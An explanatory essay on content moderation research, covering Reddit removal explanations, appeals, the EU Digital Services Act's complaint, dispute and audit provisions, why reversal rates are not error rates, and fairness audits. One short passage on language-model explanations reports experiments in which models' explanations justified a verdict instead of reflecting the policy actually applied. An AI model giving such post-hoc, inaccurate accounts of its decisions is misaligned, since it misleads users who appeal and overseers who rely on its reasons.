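Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed a few hours earlier. Reddit's many communities have their own rules and volunteer moderators. Only 24% of those surveyed agreed that the removal was fair, and 60% disagreed. In written answers, 37% said they didn't understand the reason. Because Reddit didn't automatically notify people, 42% hadn't noticed the removal until the researchers contacted them.

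The 40% who had received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair and slightly more likely to say they would post again. Whether they thought a person or a bot had provided the explanation made no significant difference. Users rated removals as fairer when the explanation told them something new and when the rules were clear. But people who had read the rules before posting considered the removal less fair. Some of them said they had followed the rules and their post was removed anyway.

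The researchers didn't check whether the removals were correct, and thought they couldn't because they were outsiders to each community. The survey therefore doesn't show whether users who accepted an explanation had actually broken a rule or had just believed a bad explanation.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. In a study of about 10,000 Reddit users described by the UF Warrington College of Business, removal was associated with fewer later violations and more upvotes, particularly when users received an explanation.

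These studies didn't assign explanations at random. Moderators may explain more to people who seem well-meaning and would have improved anyway. Someone who writes an unusually bad comment will also tend to write a better one next time, whatever the moderators do. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) addressed this second problem by using the delay before a removal, when the commenter may still be posting. They found that removals in the Reddit community ChangeMyView reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but found no evidence that removals improved behaviour in other ways.

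#### Bots, teams and named moderators

The largest recent study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), covers 11.8 million removal explanations posted on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. The researchers used account names to sort the explanations by whether they came from bots, shared team accounts or individual moderators. They then scored each user's later compliance from 0 to 1. A high score meant that the user neither posted much less nor had an unusually large share of later posts removed.

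Compliance was 0.045 higher after a message from a bot than after one from an individual moderator, and 0.078 higher than after one from a team account. Users were also less likely to withdraw after a bot's message. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an automated message feels less like a personal judgement, while a team account gives users no specific person to appeal to.

Bots mostly handle easier cases, though. More than half of their explanations concerned account issues, such as an account being too new to post. Only 0.5% concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 3.8% for individual moderators and 7% for team accounts. The kind of violation affected compliance more than the kind of moderator. Compliance averaged 0.88 for formatting problems and 0.77 for harmful or illegal content. The advantage for bots persisted within each category and was largest for harmful content, but bots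 probably also get the clearest cases in each category.

Longer explanations were associated with more repeat removals, especially for harmful content. Zhou and colleagues think a long justification can signal how serious the matter is and provoke resistance. Moderators may also write more when a case is already serious, which would produce the same pattern. The study tested 480 combinations of wording and context, and only 33 showed a reliable effect.

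A high "compliance" score can also mean that the platform has discouraged speech that its rules allow. For example, if a moderator wrongly removes a post about racism, and its author keeps posting but never mentions racism again, the author would get a high score.

Explanations can affect other readers too. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied 636 public explanations from two large Reddit communities. People who had commented in those threads went on to post more than similar users who hadn't seen an explanation, but their posts didn't get significantly better. The researchers couldn't tell who had read the explanations, so they counted everyone who commented in a thread as having seen the explanation there.

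### Appeals that do not feel fairer

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) report a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals improved users' sense of fairness, accountability, trust or control. In the appeals they wrote, participants disputed the decision itself, but they also raised broader complaints that reviewing one post again can't settle, about the use of automation, the inconsistency of the system and the purpose of moderation.

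An appeal can succeed without fixing the problem that prompted it. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recount in *Contestability For Content Moderation* how Facebook's "real name" software repeatedly suspended Native Americans with names such as Brown Eyes and Lone Hill. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, and many others appealed, but Facebook did not change the software until the community went to the press. The researchers held nine workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had harmed. Participants mostly wanted better communication, more compassion and representation of people like themselves in how decisions are made.

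Some users find even individual appeals hard to use. Are's *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* describes the barriers that activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users faced when they tried to recover posts or accounts through automated appeals.

Giving users a say in how a moderation system works may raise their trust more than explaining it to them. In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) told participants that AI, people or both had classified a post. The experiment also varied whether the system explained itself, whether participants could give it feedback, and whether it flagged the post. Penn State reports 676 participants, or about 38 for each of the 18 combinations. Explaining how the system worked helped, but letting participants suggest changes raised trust more.

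Trust also depended on what people already believed. According to Penn State, conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation, and the researchers think this may be because they distrust the media and social media companies. These findings don't show that the AI deserved the trust. A platform might get much of the same benefit by inviting suggestions and ignoring them all, at least until users noticed.

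Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor test of fair treatment. Suppose one platform wrongly removes 1% of acceptable posts and sends curt notices, while another wrongly removes 4% and sends warm, detailed ones. Users might well rate the second platform as fairer. Better ratings don't show that the decisions have improved, but explanations are still useful because people can't contest a reason they never received.

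### Explanations written by language models

Many removal notices are stock messages. Language models could write a separate explanation for every post at little cost. When Meta announced its new AI systems in March 2026, the Oversight Board named better explanations as a possible benefit, but also warned that the models can produce false information.

A fluent explanation may also have little to do with the decision. In training experiments by Liu and colleagues, explanations increasingly justified a verdict instead of applying the policy. A user who received such an explanation could use an appeal to dispute a reason that played no part in the removal.

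People who receive the same decision may also get explanations of different quality. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with two equally qualified job applicants rejected by an AI system. The system tells one which gap to address before reapplying, but tells the other only that they don't meet the requirements. A moderation system could also give unequal explanations to people who write in different dialects, and error rates would not reveal it. An auditor could test for this by submitting matched posts that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention, then comparing how specific and useful the explanations are.

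Models can also help people who report posts. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment with AI suggestions for people reporting illegal content in Germany. The model was instructed to cite the relevant rule in plain language, and raters judged the resulting explanations on criteria including clarity, persuasiveness and adequacy. The explanations also need to be checked against the law, because a persuasive report about a lawful post can lead to a wrongful removal.

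### Redress under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the DSA gives users in the European Union at least six months to complain to a platform, free of charge. They can complain if they lost a post or an account, or if the platform rejected a report they made. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives good enough grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone. Constantin reports that some people who wrongly lost Meta accounts could appeal only to AI. If those people were in the EU, this would probably conflict with Article 20.

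Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator, and they don't have to complain to the platform first. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide, and their decisions aren't binding. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, opened in late 2024 with start-up money from the trust that funds the Oversight Board. It can decide for the user by default when a platform doesn't provide the disputed post, so a default decision doesn't establish that the removal was wrong.

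*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites the European Commission's figures for the Act's first two years. Users contested about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million (about 30%). Outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases.

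To appeal a decision, a user has to know what to contest, and the public record of each decision isn't much help. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions that a decision record should answer. The format of the EU's database of statements of reasons covers four of them fully and two partly. The format has no place to record how to challenge the decision or whether someone could work through it again from the record.

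Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the post fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. A language model did the initial coding and Brandes checked it, so the exact counts are uncertain. The private notice sent to the user may contain more, because the Act requires it to explain how to seek redress.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

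People choose which decisions to contest, so the 30% doesn't mean that platforms get 30% of all their decisions wrong. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them by mistake, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The table shows what happens when appealing is difficult and when it takes one click.

| | Difficult to appeal | Easy to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 1,000 | 3,000 |
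| Appeals against correct removals | 950 | 19,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 51% | 14% |
| Share of all removals reversed | 1% | 3% |
| Share of all removals that were wrong | 5% | 5% |

The easy system corrects three times as many mistakes, yet its reversal rate makes the platform look far more accurate. A newspaper comparing the two rates would conclude that moderation had improved, even though the same number of removals were wrong.

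Appeal reviewers make mistakes, and they may make the same ones as the system they are checking. If both misinterpret a dialect, its speakers will lose their posts and then their appeals, and the low reversal rate will make the original decisions look sound.

The 52% from the outside bodies is even less representative. It comes from disputes brought by people persistent enough to find one of these bodies, often over decisions the platform has already refused to change. The Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts do bind Meta, picks a small number of cases because they are difficult or important, so the rate at which it overrules Meta can't be generalised to ordinary removals.

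### What reversals can prove

Reversals can still show the minimum number of mistakes a platform made. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, use this minimum to check whether a platform has kept its error rate below a promised limit. Suppose a platform removes one million posts and later reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, at least 47,000 removals, or 4.7%, were wrong. A platform that had promised to keep wrongful removals below 3% would have broken that promise, even if all the removals that nobody appealed were correct.

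Some reversals may not be genuine admissions of error. A promise of 3% allows 30,000 wrongful removals, so the conclusion fails only if more than 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals don't count, which is 36.2%. In general, if a share *ε* of the reversals doesn't count, the platform has missed its target when:

(1 − *ε*) × reversals / removals > promised error rate

This result holds even though users choose whether to appeal. If only a tenth of wrongly removed users appeal, the count is far too low, but it can't be too high. The platform also doesn't have to wait for every appeal to finish. In the example, it passes 30,000 reversals once about 64% of them have arrived.

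The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Each reversal concerns one of the million removals, and nobody has counted it twice. Reversals in a given month may belong to removals from the month before, so matching totals by calendar month isn't enough.
- The second reviewer used the same evidence, the same policy and the same standard of proof as the original decision.
- The reviewer was right to reverse the removal, except in the share *ε*.
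- The platform set its target in advance, and the target applied to these particular removals.

The second assumption excludes many of the most useful appeals. If the football fan from the earlier example explains the club's nickname and the platform restores the comment, the reviewer has used new evidence, so the reversal doesn't count towards the bound. Restorations out of goodwill or after a policy change don't count either. Agarwal and colleagues describe the 36.2% as a wide margin, since a platform would have to be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it granted. For hate speech, where decisions often depend on context, it seems quite possible that a third of successful appeals rest on new information.

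The paper has a similar check for missed violations. If users report 140,000 posts that the platform left up, and the platform agrees on the same evidence that all of them broke the rules, it missed at least 140,000 violations. Even if all one million removals were correct, recall could be no higher than 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%. The million must count every correct removal of that kind of content, including those by other teams or software, or this upper limit will be too low.

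#### Comparing reversals with an internal audit

Comparing reversals with the platform's own audit of a sample seems natural. If the audit showed, with 97.5% confidence, that at most 25,000 of the million removals were wrong, the 47,000 genuine reversals would contradict that result, and a critic might call this proof that moderation had deteriorated.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this comparison tests the audit and the records, not how well the platform moderates. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures it correctly, the audit's upper limit rises too. With a sound audit and sound records, reversals therefore exceed the limit at most 2.5% of the time, however bad moderation is. When they do exceed it, a published figure or the records behind it are probably wrong, which is still useful for a regulator to know.

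#### A check with nothing to test

The paper is theoretical and doesn't apply the check to Meta's records or anyone else's. Outsiders couldn't easily run the check either, because the DSA doesn't require platforms to declare in advance an accuracy target against which reversals could be judged.

The Act also lets platforms define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed, in which case reversals can't be used to check the accuracy figure. Under that definition, the platform in the example would report 95.3% accuracy. If it granted only half as many appeals, the figure would rise to almost 97.7%, even if its decisions were no better.

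Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish error targets in advance, along with the number of decisions that users could appeal and the number reversed. Platforms would be tempted to set targets they couldn't miss, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring them to publish the targets they use internally. The number open to appeal matters because if users can appeal only 2% of removals, the share reversed can't exceed a 3% target, even when the platform has missed it.

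Passing the check would prove very little. According to the paper, the check can't establish fairness or detect discrimination. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts in each of two languages. It makes 4,000 mistakes in the first, where 60% of the wrongly removed users appeal, and 8,000 in the second, where only 15% do, perhaps because the appeal form is hard to use in their language. If every appeal succeeds, the platform reverses 2,400 removals in the first language and only 1,200 in the second, even though it made twice as many mistakes in the second.

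### Independent audits and researcher access

Someone outside the platform has to examine a sample of decisions to learn about mistakes that nobody appealed. Two parts of the DSA could allow this at the largest platforms.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors can demand data and explanations that the public can't see. Platforms must publish the audit reports but may leave out confidential material. Auditors mainly judge whether a platform has met its legal duties. Because the Act sets no maximum error rate, a platform could do well in an audit and still make many more mistakes in one language than in another. The auditor could criticise that gap under the platform's duty to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. Platforms choose their own auditors,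 although the Act bars firms that have recently done related work for them.

Researchers can compare audit reports with a platform's other disclosures. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn did this for Instagram in 2026, using its transparency reports, its statements in the EU database, a risk assessment and an independent audit. They treat discrepancies as a reason to investigate the reporting, but a discrepancy can't show how many posts Instagram wrongly removed.

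Article 40 lets researchers request data that is already public on a platform, which excludes removed posts. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. The internal data is more promising for research on fairness, because it could include removed posts and the reasons and scores behind each decision.

Getting the data has been difficult. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, June 2025) reported that application forms were hard to find, eligibility rules were often too strict, and platforms replied slowly and vaguely. The data they did provide often came with too little documentation. The detailed EU rules for access to internal data took effect only that October, so these complaints mostly concern the earlier system. The Commission's actions against X, Meta and TikTok over public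 data suggest that access to this simpler kind of data remained a problem.

The same paper proposes using internal data to check the public database. Researchers would take the posts that a platform restricted during a given period, work out what each statement of reasons should contain, and compare that with what the platform filed. This would reveal missing or misleading statements. Because the proposal relies on AI to classify the posts, native speakers would have to check at least a sample.

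#### What a fairness audit would need

An audit of fairness between languages would need speakers of each language to judge random samples of removed posts and posts left up, without knowing what the platform had decided. Platforms would have to keep removed posts long enough for this. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) shows the value of examining the posts themselves, not only users' feelings about moderation, by analysing Arabic content that Facebook removed during the Palestine–Israel conflict. The auditor would also need the scores, thresholds and model versions to find out whether a gap between languages comes from the classifier, the threshold or human reviewers.

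Fairness between groups of users is harder to audit because platforms often lack the group data, and EU data protection law restricts its use. An auditor could recruit volunteers who state their own group, but the volunteers would also have to give permission for a study of their posts, including the removed ones. If a platform wrongly removes 1% of acceptable posts from one group and 2% from another, the auditor needs about 2,300 acceptable posts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number rises if many of the posts come from the same people, since one person's posts tend to resemble each other. Volunteers may also differ from other users, particularly if people join because they have had posts removed.

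An auditor can compare how often moderation misses attacks on different groups, or use matched test posts, without data about who wrote the posts. An auditor with inside access could run the test posts on Meta's moderation system and follow them through human review and appeal.
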